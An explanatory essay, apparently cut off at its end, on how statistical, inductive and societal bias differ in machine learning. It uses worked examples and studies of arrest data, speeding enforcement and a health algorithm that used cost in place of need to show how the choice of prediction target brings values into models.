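# Statistical bias and societal bias in machine learning: how an unclear target brings values into models

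## What does bias mean in statistics, in machine learning and in public debate?

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value. In machine learning, where programs derive general rules from examples, bias also means the assumptions that lead a program to choose one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. In public debate, a biased system is an unfair one. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe this popular sense as unjustified differences in a model's performance between groups, such as those defined by race, gender or class. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, add a legal sense, in which bias means judgement based on prejudice rather than on an impartial look at the facts.

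All of these can apply to a single system. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, for example, the model's predictions of who will repay depend on assumptions that somebody built in. Even if those predictions are right on average, they may perpetuate an old injustice in who gets credit.

### Estimates and their targets

An estimator is a rule that turns data into an estimate of some quantity, and that quantity is the estimator's target. Someone who measures a hundred residents of a city and averages their heights is using an estimator whose target is the mean height of everyone in the city. A different hundred residents would give a slightly different answer. If one could draw the sample over and over and average all the answers, the result would be the expected value of the estimate, written E[estimate]. The definition, as Turney gives it in *How to Shift Bias* (1996), is then:

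statistical bias = E[estimate] − true value

A tape measure with its first two centimetres missing produces a bias of two centimetres, and a bigger sample does nothing to cure it. Variance is the other source of error: how much the estimate would change with a fresh sample. (Formally, it is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own expected value.) The two add up in a simple way:

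mean squared error = bias² + variance

This is because the error of any single estimate is the sum of two differences, one between the estimate and the average of all estimates, and the other between that average and the truth. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross-term, and the cross-term averages to zero because the estimates' deviations from their own average cancel out.

Statistical bias is not a fault in itself, and practitioners often accept some of it on purpose. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give the usual reason, which is that a biased estimator can have much lower variance on small samples. Suppose one estimator has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so its mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A second estimator has no bias and a variance of 9, so its mean squared error is 9. Someone who will see only one sample and wants the smaller squared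 error should choose the biased estimator.

A trained model is an estimator too, except that its target is a whole function, with one value for every possible input. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, worked out how the error of such a model divides. Let x be the details of a loan application and y the recorded outcome, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. Write m(x) for the average outcome among all applicants with details x, f(x) for the prediction of a model trained on one particular data set, and f̄(x) for the average prediction over all the data sets of that size that chance might have supplied. For a new applicant with details x, the expected squared error is:

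E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − m(x))²] + (f̄(x) − m(x))² + E[(f(x) − f̄(x))²]

The terms on the right are noise, squared bias and variance, in that order. If 80 per cent of applicants with a certain file repay, even a model that predicts exactly 0.8 will miss on each person, since each either repays or does not. The noise term is then 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the training method predicts 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 from one data set to the next, squared bias and variance add 0.01 each, for a total of 0.18. Better training can remove the 0.02 due to bias and variance, but the 0.16 will remain unless the bank collects more details about its applicants, which changes x.

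Geman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a method that predicts by averaging the outcomes of the k most similar past cases. With k = 1 the bias is small, but the prediction hangs on a single past borrower and so has a high variance. With k equal to the whole data set, every applicant gets the bank's overall repayment rate. That figure hardly moves between samples, and it is wrong for everyone whose prospects differ from the average. In many problems the best k lies somewhere between. (They also concluded that the neural networks of 1992 were largely inadequate for hard problems of perception. Later networks overturned that verdict, but the decomposition never depended on it.)

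In this equation, m(x) is the average recorded outcome for given inputs, though it is treated as the truth and often called the "true function". Geman and colleagues call y the "desired response", and whoever decided what to record as y also determined m(x). A bank that records whether a borrower repaid a loan in full within five years has a different m(x) from a bank that records whether the borrower ever missed an instalment. A model's statistical bias changes with that choice even if its predictions stay the same, and no one can tell from the equation whether the bank recorded the wrong thing.

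### Assumptions that let a program generalize

A finite set of examples fits many general rules, which philosophers call underdetermination. For instance, infinitely many curves pass exactly through any ten points on a graph, but they differ between and beyond those points. A learning program therefore needs some basis for preferring one curve to another. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (not the Mitchell of the fairness catalogue above) called that basis bias. Gordon and desJardins quote his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. It is now usually called inductive bias.

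Hellström and colleagues show where it enters the mathematics. The designer first picks a set Ω of permitted functions, for instance all straight lines. Training then searches Ω for the function f with the smallest total squared error on the examples:

choose f in Ω to minimize Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The designer chooses Ω, the set of functions to search, and the examples guide the search within it. If Ω is too large, the chosen function fits accidents in the data and does badly on new cases. If Ω is too small, no function in it fits either the old cases or the new ones. How the search proceeds and when it stops also favor some functions over others.

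So inductive bias is an assumption and statistical bias is a measured gap, and the first can shrink the second or widen it. Turney's appendix has a toy model that makes the relation exact. A learner has to guess a hidden digit, 0 or 1. With probability s it follows a built-in assumption about the digit, and otherwise it copies the training data, which is wrong with probability p. The strength of the inductive bias is s. When the assumption is correct, the size of the statistical bias is (1 − s)p. When the assumption is wrong, it is (1 − s)p + s. With p at 10 per cent, Turney's formulas give these values, rounded to two places:

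| Built-in assumption | Size of statistical bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Strong and correct (s = 0.8) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Strong and wrong (s = 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Absolute and correct (s = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute and wrong (s = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, a learner with an absolute and mistaken assumption has zero variance because it returns the same wrong answer from every data set. Stability across samples is therefore no evidence that an assumption is correct. Turney considers a strong assumption risky without high confidence that it suits the problem, and adds that such confidence is usually missing. Philosophers dispute whether the choice of assumptions is also a moral matter.

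### Societal bias

People who complain of "biased data" may mean either of two things, which Mitchell and colleagues distinguish. The first is a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. For example, repayment records that count only loans from formal banks understate the reliability of immigrants who borrowed and repaid informally, and better records would fix this.

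They call the other kind societal bias, meaning objectionable social patterns that remain in the data even when the sample is representative and every measurement is accurate. In their example, arrest records are a poor measure of crime where the police target some groups more than others. This measurement error has a social cause, so the two categories overlap. But even perfect measurements of crime, which would have no statistical bias, would still be biased in the normative sense, because on this view crime rates themselves reflect societal bias, including bias in how a society defines crime. Mitchell and colleagues warn that problems of this second kind may have no technical solution.

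They use "statistical bias" for the whole first category, which is looser than the formula for estimators, as they acknowledge in a footnote. In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, not of data. A list of past loans is neither biased nor unbiased until someone uses it to estimate something. They mean the bias that unrepresentative data, measurement error or a badly specified model can cause in a later estimate. The distinction matters because the phrase "biased data" makes it easy to overlook what the data are for.

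The definition of societal bias also has a weakness, because it depends on the word "objectionable". Mitchell and colleagues object to the patterns because a policy built on them would run counter to the decision-maker's goals. Read literally, this means that a lender who is content with the present distribution of credit would face no societal bias. That can hardly be what they meant, so somebody other than the decision-maker must have standing to object.

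Attempts to measure societal bias run into the same difficulty. Hellström and colleagues describe a score for whether a data set links an activity to one gender. For cooking, the score is the number of times "cooking" occurs with "woman", divided by the number of times it occurs with either "woman" or "man". A score above one half indicates bias, and in the data set they discuss, cooking occurred disproportionately often with women. But the benchmark of one half is a choice, and a researcher who wanted the data to match the world would compare the score with the share of cooking that women actually do.

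### One word or several?

Researchers do not use the word "bias" consistently. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, searched databases and conference proceedings for papers with "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 16,464. They removed duplicates and kept only English-language papers published after 2000, which left 14,355, then filtered for terms from artificial intelligence, which left 6,520. They analysed the abstracts with a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. Of the 39 topics it produced, 24 stayed stable over three runs. Human coders discarded six of those as incoherent or irrelevant, leaving 18.

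The meaning of bias differs widely across those 18 topics. In work on fairness, bias is discrimination based on attributes such as gender or race. In predictive modelling, it is systematic error. Researchers who design search algorithms introduce bias deliberately, as a preference that steers the search towards promising solutions. Some computer vision researchers build in the human tendency to look at the centre of a picture because it improves their predictions of where people look. Jarrahi and colleagues sort the topics into four themes (algorithmic, application-specific, data, and social and ethical bias) and identify two broad conceptions across them. The technical conception defines bias as a persistent divergence from accuracy. In the sociotechnical conception, bias is a departure from equal or fair outcomes for social groups, and it arises from how a system interacts with its setting.

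This is good evidence that researchers use the word differently, but weaker evidence that they disagree, because a search for "bias" collects papers that use it in any sense. In one topic "bias" is an adjustable number inside a neural network, and in another it is a smooth distortion in images from magnetic resonance scanners. Engineers who use the word in these ways are not disagreeing with anyone about fairness. The grouping into themes is also rougher than the list of topics. For example, the survey puts the topic on search algorithms under data bias, which it places on the sociotechnical side, although that topic is about neither data nor society. Jarrahi and colleagues say that the mapping is not rigid and that topics may reflect patterns in the papers other than ideas about bias.

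In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum separated neutral from morally weighted uses of the word "bias", in the work that also gave the field its categories of preexisting, technical and emergent bias. Danks and London use the neutral sense and define bias as deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral or legal, among other kinds, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the employment figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists, so both professions deviate from the general population. Whether either deviation is a moral bias depends on a moral standard for how jobs ought to be distributed, which employment figures cannot supply. Danks and London also describe a developer who trains a model for allocating healthcare on data that show a desired distribution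 instead of the existing one, so as not to prolong a bad state of affairs. The developer introduces a statistical bias in order to avoid a moral one.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, object that this definition is too broad. Every crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from the standard for the team, but nobody would call either one bias. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Kelly's 2022 account. Kelly mainly argues that bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, which makes it bad by definition. But people also call a coin biased without meaning it as a criticism. Kelly explains this shared usage by arguing that both sorts of bias typically break a symmetry, an expectation that two things will come out alike. Waters and Honenberger turn this secondary point into their definition of bias as the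 violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context.

In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) points out counterexamples to the norm-based layer in both directions. A person who always mispronounces "Gödel" departs systematically from a norm without being biased. The human visual system assumes that light comes from above and interprets shading accordingly, which vision scientists call a bias even though it usually helps. Johnson defends a rival account, on which a bias is whatever guides a reasoner to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. This account is close to Tom Mitchell's 1980 idea and similarly neutral. It fits the visual example well, but it needs a further theory to tell good biases from bad ones.

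The symmetry definition is broader than Kelly's norms and narrower than Danks and London's standards, but it matches the statistical formula only loosely. An unbiased estimator can have asymmetric errors, with many small ones on one side and a few large ones on the other, as long as they cancel on average. The definition also depends heavily on the qualification "relevant in the context". For example, Waters and Honenberger class hospital records with more prostate cancer among men than among women as acceptable, but a language model whose internal representation of "doctor" lies closer to "male" than to "female" as unacceptable. Both break a symmetry between the sexes, so distinguishing them requires a judgement about fairness that the definition does not supply.

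## Why can the same estimate be unbiased for one target and biased for another?

The same estimate can have a different statistical bias for every target someone compares it with. Write T for the quantity that the labels record and T* for the quantity that the decision-maker means. Adding and subtracting T splits the average error into two parts:

E[estimate] − T* = (E[estimate] − T) + (T − T*)

The term (E[estimate] − T) is ordinary statistical bias, measured against the recorded quantity T. The term (T − T*) is target mismatch, the difference between T and the quantity the decision-maker wanted, T*. This mismatch arises when a hospital records spending on patients but wants to know their medical need, or when a court records arrests but wants to know about offending.

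### Two districts

Suppose a court wants to predict how likely people from two districts, North and South, are to commit an offence within a year. In each district, 20 per cent of residents commit one offence that year and the rest commit none. The police never arrest an innocent person, but they arrest the offender for half of the offences in North and a quarter in South. So 10 per cent of North's residents and 5 per cent of South's have an arrest recorded that year.

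A model that gets those arrest rates right on average is statistically unbiased when the target is arrests. If the court treats its estimates as estimates of offending, they are 10 points too low for North and 15 points too low for South. The court would also conclude that people from North are twice as likely to offend as people from South, when they are equally likely to. If the police had detected half of the offences in both districts, the model would still have understated offending, but the comparison between districts would have been right. The comparison is wrong because the measurement error is greater for one group than for the other, which Mitchell and colleagues call differential measurement error.

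More records of the same kind do not reduce the bias. With a random sample of 1,000 residents of North, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the arrest rate runs from about 8.1 to 11.9 per cent. With 100,000 residents, it runs from about 9.8 to 10.2 per cent. The true rate of offending, 20 per cent, is far outside both intervals, so the larger sample only makes the court more confident in a wrong estimate of offending.

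Testing the model on new cases would not expose the problem either, because the developer would score its predictions against arrests again. In this example an arrest rate is the rate of offending multiplied by the rate of detection, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. All three histories in this table would leave arrest rates of 10 per cent in North and 5 per cent in South:

| History | Offending in North | Detection in North | Offending in South | Detection in South |
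|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal policing | 20% | half | 20% | a quarter |
| Complete policing | 10% | all | 5% | all |
| Hidden offending in South | 10% | all | 20% | a quarter |

In the last history, the district with fewer arrests has twice as many offenders. An analyst with only the arrest records cannot tell which history is true.

### Biases that cancel

The two brackets can have opposite signs, and then one offsets the other. Suppose the developer learns the detection rates and divides each arrest estimate by them. Then 10 ÷ 0.5 and 5 ÷ 0.25 both give 20 per cent. As estimates of arrests, the new figures are 10 and 15 points too high. As estimates of offending, they have no bias:

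North: 10 + (−10) = 0

South: 15 + (−15) = 0

An auditor who checked the corrected model against arrest records would report a large bias, and would be right about arrests.

The correction is accurate only if the detection rates it uses are accurate. If the police in South detect half of the offences rather than a quarter, the offending rate there is 10 per cent. The raw estimate of 5 per cent is then 5 points too low, and the corrected estimate of 20 per cent is 10 points too high. Dividing by a quarter also multiplies the standard error by four, from about 0.7 points to 2.8 for a sample of 1,000 people from South.

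In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London give examples besides the healthcare model trained on desired data in which developers introduce a statistical bias to remove a bias of another kind. To comply with the law, a developer may withhold legally protected information from a model, which may make its predictions statistically biased. To respect a moral norm, designers may forbid an autonomous weapon to fire near a protected historical site, which makes it deviate from what an unrestricted system would do. The biases in these cases cancel in a looser sense than those in the two districts. A moral norm is seldom a number in the same units as the estimate, so we usually can't check that the two deviations add up to zero.

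### Accurate records of an unjust world

A moral objection can remain even when both brackets are zero. Suppose instead that the police detect every offence, and that 20 per cent of North's residents offend, compared with 10 per cent of South's, because employers and banks abandoned North decades ago. Arrest records now measure offending perfectly, as in the thought experiment from Mitchell and colleagues. If a court uses accurate predictions to detain more people from North, it makes them bear the consequences of a deprivation they did not choose. If it ignores the predictions, it may leave more people exposed to crime, many of them also in North, and better measurement cannot settle which outcome is worse.

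The answer depends partly on what the court does with a prediction. Researchers often treat pretrial decisions as a choice between release and detention, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that courts could also offer transport to hearings, childcare, text-message reminders or help finding work. A high predicted risk can be a reason to spend more on such help, and residents of North would have much less cause to complain about that use. Societies also sometimes decide that an accurate fact should stop counting against a person. US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and the developers of one pretrial tool put a time limit on past failures to appear in court.

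Zajko (2020) objects in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that engineers who blame unequal results on "biased data" tend to treat the inequality itself as outside their job. The data in this version of North and South are not faulty, so that explanation would not apply here.

Once the target is specified, a model can therefore have statistical bias, societal bias, both or neither. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh. If it drives only there, it may have neither kind of bias. If its makers sell it throughout the United States, its model of how Americans drive is statistically biased, though local driving customs do nobody an injustice. The perfectly recorded offences in North and South have societal bias but no statistical bias. The original example has both if the police watch North more closely because they distrust the minority that lives there,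 and the court's target is offending. If the target is arrests instead, the statistical bias disappears, but the policing is still unjust.

### Traits that matter and traits that people can record

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) presents a general framework for the gap between what decision-makers want to know and what they can measure. Its "construct space" contains the traits on which a decision should ideally be based, and a measure of how similar any two people really are for the purpose of that decision. The "observed space" contains what someone can record, and the "decision space" contains the outcomes. For example, a college admissions office may care about applicants' grit but have only a score from a self-report survey. That score may be a noisy measure of grit, or a mixture of several traits in unknown proportions.

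On their definition, a procedure is fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive outcomes that are close together. Nobody can check this directly because nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who calls a procedure fair is assuming something about it. Friedler and colleagues describe two rival assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": the act of recording roughly preserves the distances between people, so that two applicants who look alike on paper really are alike.
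- "We're all equal": the relevant traits have nearly the same distribution in every group, so that any large difference between groups in the records comes from how people made the records.

They call it structural bias when recording distorts the differences between groups more than the differences within them. Their example is the SAT, a US college admissions test, because other researchers had found that its verbal questions work differently for African-American test-takers.

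Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, give simpler, exact versions of both assumptions. Let Y′ be the trait that matters, Y the recorded outcome and Z a person's group. Faithful records means that Y′ = Y, and equal groups means that Y′ is independent of Z. For North and South, if the records are faithful, target mismatch is zero and the history of complete policing is true. If the groups are equal, that history is false, but the offending rate need not be 20 per cent. Both districts could have a rate of 10 per cent, with the police detecting every offence in North and half in South. The equal-groups assumption fixes only the ratio between the detection rates, at two to one.

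The choice of assumption determines which procedures are defensible, and no procedure is safe under both. Friedler and colleagues show that if the records are faithful, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly is fair, while a rule that equalizes outcomes between groups can be unfair to individuals. If the recording process has made the groups look more different than they are, the rule based on similar records carries that distortion into the decisions. Equalizing outcomes avoids this if the groups really are alike on the trait that matters, but otherwise it discriminates against the group that does better on that trait.

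Friedler and colleagues allow two readings of "we're all equal". The first is a factual claim that the groups do not differ. The second is a moral claim that decision-makers should treat the groups as if they were the same, even though they differ, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The mathematics is the same for both readings, so the framework covers them with a single axiom. But a reliable survey that found twice as much offending in North would refute only the factual claim.

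Yeom and Tschantz think that neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They propose a scale between the two, on which a number α gives the share of the recorded gap that is real:

gap in Y′ = α × gap in Y

North and South differ by 5 points in arrests. If α = 0, they do not differ in offending; if α = 0.4, they differ by 2 points; and if α = 1, they differ by 5. Allowing values between 0 and 1 is more realistic than choosing between the extremes, but because α cannot exceed 1, the formula cannot represent a real gap larger than the recorded one. If South has hidden offending, the real gap is 10 points, which would require α = 2. The formula also measures only the size of the gap, so it does not show that South has more offenders in this case.

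Arrest records are not enough to estimate α, so we need evidence from outside the police, such as surveys of victims, anonymous reports by offenders or instruments that register every offence. These sources also contain errors, since victims can misremember and offenders can lie. But their errors have different causes from those in arrest records, so agreement between the sources is some evidence that they are accurate.

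### How well do arrests measure offending?

Nashville and Memphis, Tennessee, closely resemble the two districts. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent of the simple assaults known to the police led to an arrest, compared with 26 per cent in Memphis. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) report this comparison in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, which analyses about 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both listed as either Black or White. They warn that a risk score trained on arrests from both cities should be expected to understate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis.

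In the raw figures for these crimes, police arrested 56 per cent of White offenders and 42 per cent of Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern that critics of arrest data often expect. The rates were 36 and 19 per cent for robbery, with smaller gaps for murder (73 and 67) and rape (27 and 25). Black offenders made up 76 per cent of the robbers in the incident records, but these arrest rates imply that they made up only about 63 per cent of those arrested. Robbery arrests therefore understated a racial difference in the incident records, a possibility that a scale from 0 to 1 leaves out.

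Geography explains much of this. Within both Memphis and Nashville, the police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, where arrests are rare, compared with 5 per cent of those by White offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less, but they could not separate these explanations with their data. When they tried to isolate the role of race with regression, the size and even the direction of the association changed with the sample, so they drew no causal conclusion. Their records also cover only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent victimizations in 2019.

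In the United States in 2018, the racial makeup of people arrested for nonfatal violent crime was close to that of the offenders victims described. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) compared national arrest data with a government survey of victims in 151,055 households. Victims described 35 per cent of the offenders in incidents they had reported to the police as Black and 48 per cent as White. Among people arrested for such crimes, 33 per cent were Black and 46 per cent White. For serious nonfatal violence (rape, robbery and aggravated assault), Beck found no statistically significant difference between the survey and the arrests for either group.

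The shares did not match for Hispanic people, who made up 13 per cent of offenders in the reported incidents but 18 per cent of arrestees. Survey error may explain part of that gap, because victims could not tell whether the offender was Hispanic in 9 per cent of incidents with one offender and 12 per cent of those with several. Even where the national shares agree, high arrest rates in one city can offset low ones in another, so the agreement may not hold in the particular city where a court scores individuals.

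Violent crime is also where arrests ought to do best, because there is usually a victim to report it and the police have less discretion. Drug offences and drunk driving come to light largely because officers go looking for them. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, included these offences in a test of four risk scores on people with arrest records in Harris County, Texas. They used the same division that corrects the estimates for North and South:

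crimes = arrests ÷ arrest rate

They took the arrest rates from national surveys, using offenders' own reports for drugs and drunk driving and victims' reports for violence and theft. They then assigned the estimated unrecorded crimes at random to people of the same age, sex and race in the sample. People with more arrests for the same crime had a higher chance of being assigned one.

When Zilka and colleagues matched Black and White people of the same sex and similar age by their arrests, the Black group scored 0.5 to 2.8 points higher, with each tool's range scaled to 100 points. When they matched by the partly simulated crime records instead, the gap was 4.5 to 11 points, so an audit based on arrests alone would have missed most of the gap.

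The direction of this result follows largely from the surveys. If Black offenders face a higher arrest rate for some crimes, they will have longer arrest records than White people who committed the same crimes, and the tools give higher scores to people with more arrests. The simulation also estimates the size of the effect, but this estimate rests on assumptions that nobody can yet check, such as how unrecorded crimes are spread among people with records. When Zilka and colleagues varied these assumptions, the gap between Black and White people stayed fairly stable, but the gap between Hispanic and White people did not. They also had to use national arrest rates for a single county, and could test only tools with published formulas, which excluded COMPAS, the commercial score at the centre of a well-known dispute over racial bias.

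Speeding can be checked more directly, because a phone or a car can record it whether or not an officer is watching. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) compared police stops in 10 US cities with the recorded speeds of 270,000 drivers on about 25 million trips. The share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres an hour over the limit had almost no relation to a neighbourhood's racial make-up (a correlation of 0.04). Enforcement did vary with racial make-up, though not always in the same direction. After adjustment for speeding, police in Mesa, Arizona, made more stops in areas with more non-White residents, while police in Houston made more in Whiter areas. Averaged over the 10 cities, an area with 75 per cent non-White residents had about 20 per cent more speeding stops than an area with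 75 per cent White residents. A model trained on stops to predict speeding would therefore make different errors in different cities.

Cai and colleagues knew the make-up of neighbourhoods but not the race of the drivers whose speed they measured. Aggarwal and colleagues had data on 222,838 individual drivers for the ride service Lyft in Florida. They report in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) that minority drivers were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to receive a speeding citation than White drivers travelling at the same speed. Beckwith writes in *Rideshare data reveal discriminatory policing for speeding in Florida*, a summary from the journal's publisher, that minority drivers also paid fines 23 to 34 per cent higher and that the groups did not differ significantly in accidents or repeat offences. This is the strongest evidence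 here of target mismatch between individuals, because speed is the offence itself and the researchers measured it every few seconds. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the result may not hold for other drivers or outside Florida.

Replacing officers with cameras seems to shrink the mismatch without removing it. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024) found in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* that speed-camera tickets in Chicago matched the racial mix of drivers on a road better than police stops did. Black drivers still received a slightly larger share of camera tickets than their share of traffic, and the researchers could not identify why, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. Cameras do not record race, so the researchers inferred it from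 the neighbourhood to which the city mailed each ticket.

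## How does the choice of outcome to predict bring values into a model?

Courts have to take arrest records as the police leave them, but many developers can choose among several recorded outcomes. Suppose a hospital can afford extra nurses and appointments for 3 per cent of its patients and wants to "help the sickest". A learning program can do nothing with that aim until somebody turns it into a column in a table, with one number for each patient. That takes several decisions, each with more than one defensible answer:

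| Decision | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get the help? | Patients in the worst health | Patients whom the help would improve most |
| What counts as bad health? | Having many chronic illnesses | Being likely to need emergency care |
| Which records show it? | Diagnoses in medical files | Payments in insurance claims |
| Over what period? | The next year | The next ten years |
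| How does a prediction lead to help? | Automatic enrolment above a cut-off | A longer list for doctors to review |

The first decision is clearly a moral one. Suppose extra care would lower patient A's chance of an emergency admission next year from 60 to 55 per cent, and patient B's from 30 to 10 per cent. A hospital that puts the sickest first would pick A, while one that wants to prevent the most admissions would pick B, because the care lowers B's chance by four times as much.

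Later decisions that look technical, such as the time period and the data source, also change where patients rank on the list. A one-year period favours a patient close to a crisis over a young diabetic whose kidneys will fail in eight years. Insurance claims show only care that somebody paid for, so a patient who cannot get time off work to see a doctor looks healthier than she is.

### From "quality" to a credit score above 500

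Researchers call this work problem formulation. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe it at a US e-commerce and media company, where one of them spent six months as a data scientist. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so dealers would keep buying them.

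Staff disagreed about what quality was. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer would finance the purchase, which called for records of dealers' past decisions, and few dealers shared those. The team turned to credit scores instead, because dealers relied on them. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, which overlapped from one supplier to the next. Then the business analysts pointed out that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of approval, so the team could reduce the ranges to two classes. By then "quality" had gone through four substitutions:

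quality → can get finance → a dealer approves → credit score → score above 500

Each step made sense given the available data. But the model did little better than chance on people whose range straddled 500, and the company halted the project.

The early and late versions of the problem would have treated borrowers differently. The early version, matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them, gives nearly everyone some chance of a loan but reproduces any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The later version, a credit score cut-off at 500, might lead dealers to consider people they used to turn away, but it drops everyone below the line, including some whom dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. The cut-off may also carry over old prejudice, since credit scores can reflect earlier disadvantages. The staff never debated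 these differences, and the cost and availability of data influenced the choice far more than anyone's moral views did. This was a single project that never produced a working model, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

More recent interviews suggest that data scientists care whether a label measures what it is meant to, but will compromise on that sooner than on accuracy. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. Several had fixed minimums for predictive performance. One went ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Their standards for how well the label measured what it was meant to were more flexible and varied with the stakes.

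One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first used heart disease as the outcome. Heart disease was hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to laboratory results the model already used as inputs. This was tolerable in a project meant to demonstrate a method, though the participant would have been stricter about a model for clinical use. The switch also changed which patients counted as having complications.

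Another participant defined students' "work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades that their test scores predicted. Students who scored low on this measure were more willing to copy homework, which is some evidence for the measure. But it would also give a low score to a student who was ill or who worked nights to pay the rent. Guerdan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the interviews cannot show how common such choices are. They do show that values can enter a model without anyone intending it, because people keep outcomes that are easy to predict and drop others.

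### Cost in place of need

Many US health systems run programmes like the one in the opening example, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. To find the patients who would benefit most, a hospital would have to estimate how each would fare with and without the programme. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) explains that health systems avoid this by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most, so they only have to predict need. The widely used commercial algorithm in the study did so by predicting each patient's medical costs for the coming year.

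Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, together with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar than White patients with the same score. These measurements matter because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

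The scores were roughly accurate predictions of cost for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to distrust between Black patients and the health care system. In terms of the two-part error, statistical bias was close to zero and target mismatch differed by race. The developers had already left race out of the model's inputs, but that did not correct the difference in the label.

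To gauge the size of the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict. No hospital could know these in advance, so a better label would probably produce a smaller change.

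They tested better labels separately, by training three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. This table shows the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
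| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it had learned to predict and reasonably well on the others. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but a developer who looked only at accuracy might think it hardly mattered.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients in that data set had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Somebody still has to decide how much weight to give health and how much to give cost in such a label.

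Checking a label has since become easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study, used a screening method to compare the same three outcomes and needed records from only 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of those available. A hospital that had recorded the alternative outcomes could run a check of that size before building a full model. Tools designed to help people construct a target remain rare. In 2025 Guerdan and colleagues knew of only two, while most other systems took the target as given.

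### Radiologists' grades or patients' pain

Choosing a label can also mean choosing whose judgment counts as the truth. Hospitals store X-rays with radiologists' readings, which makes those readings a convenient label. X-rays paired with patients' reports of pain are much harder to find, according to slides published by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body.

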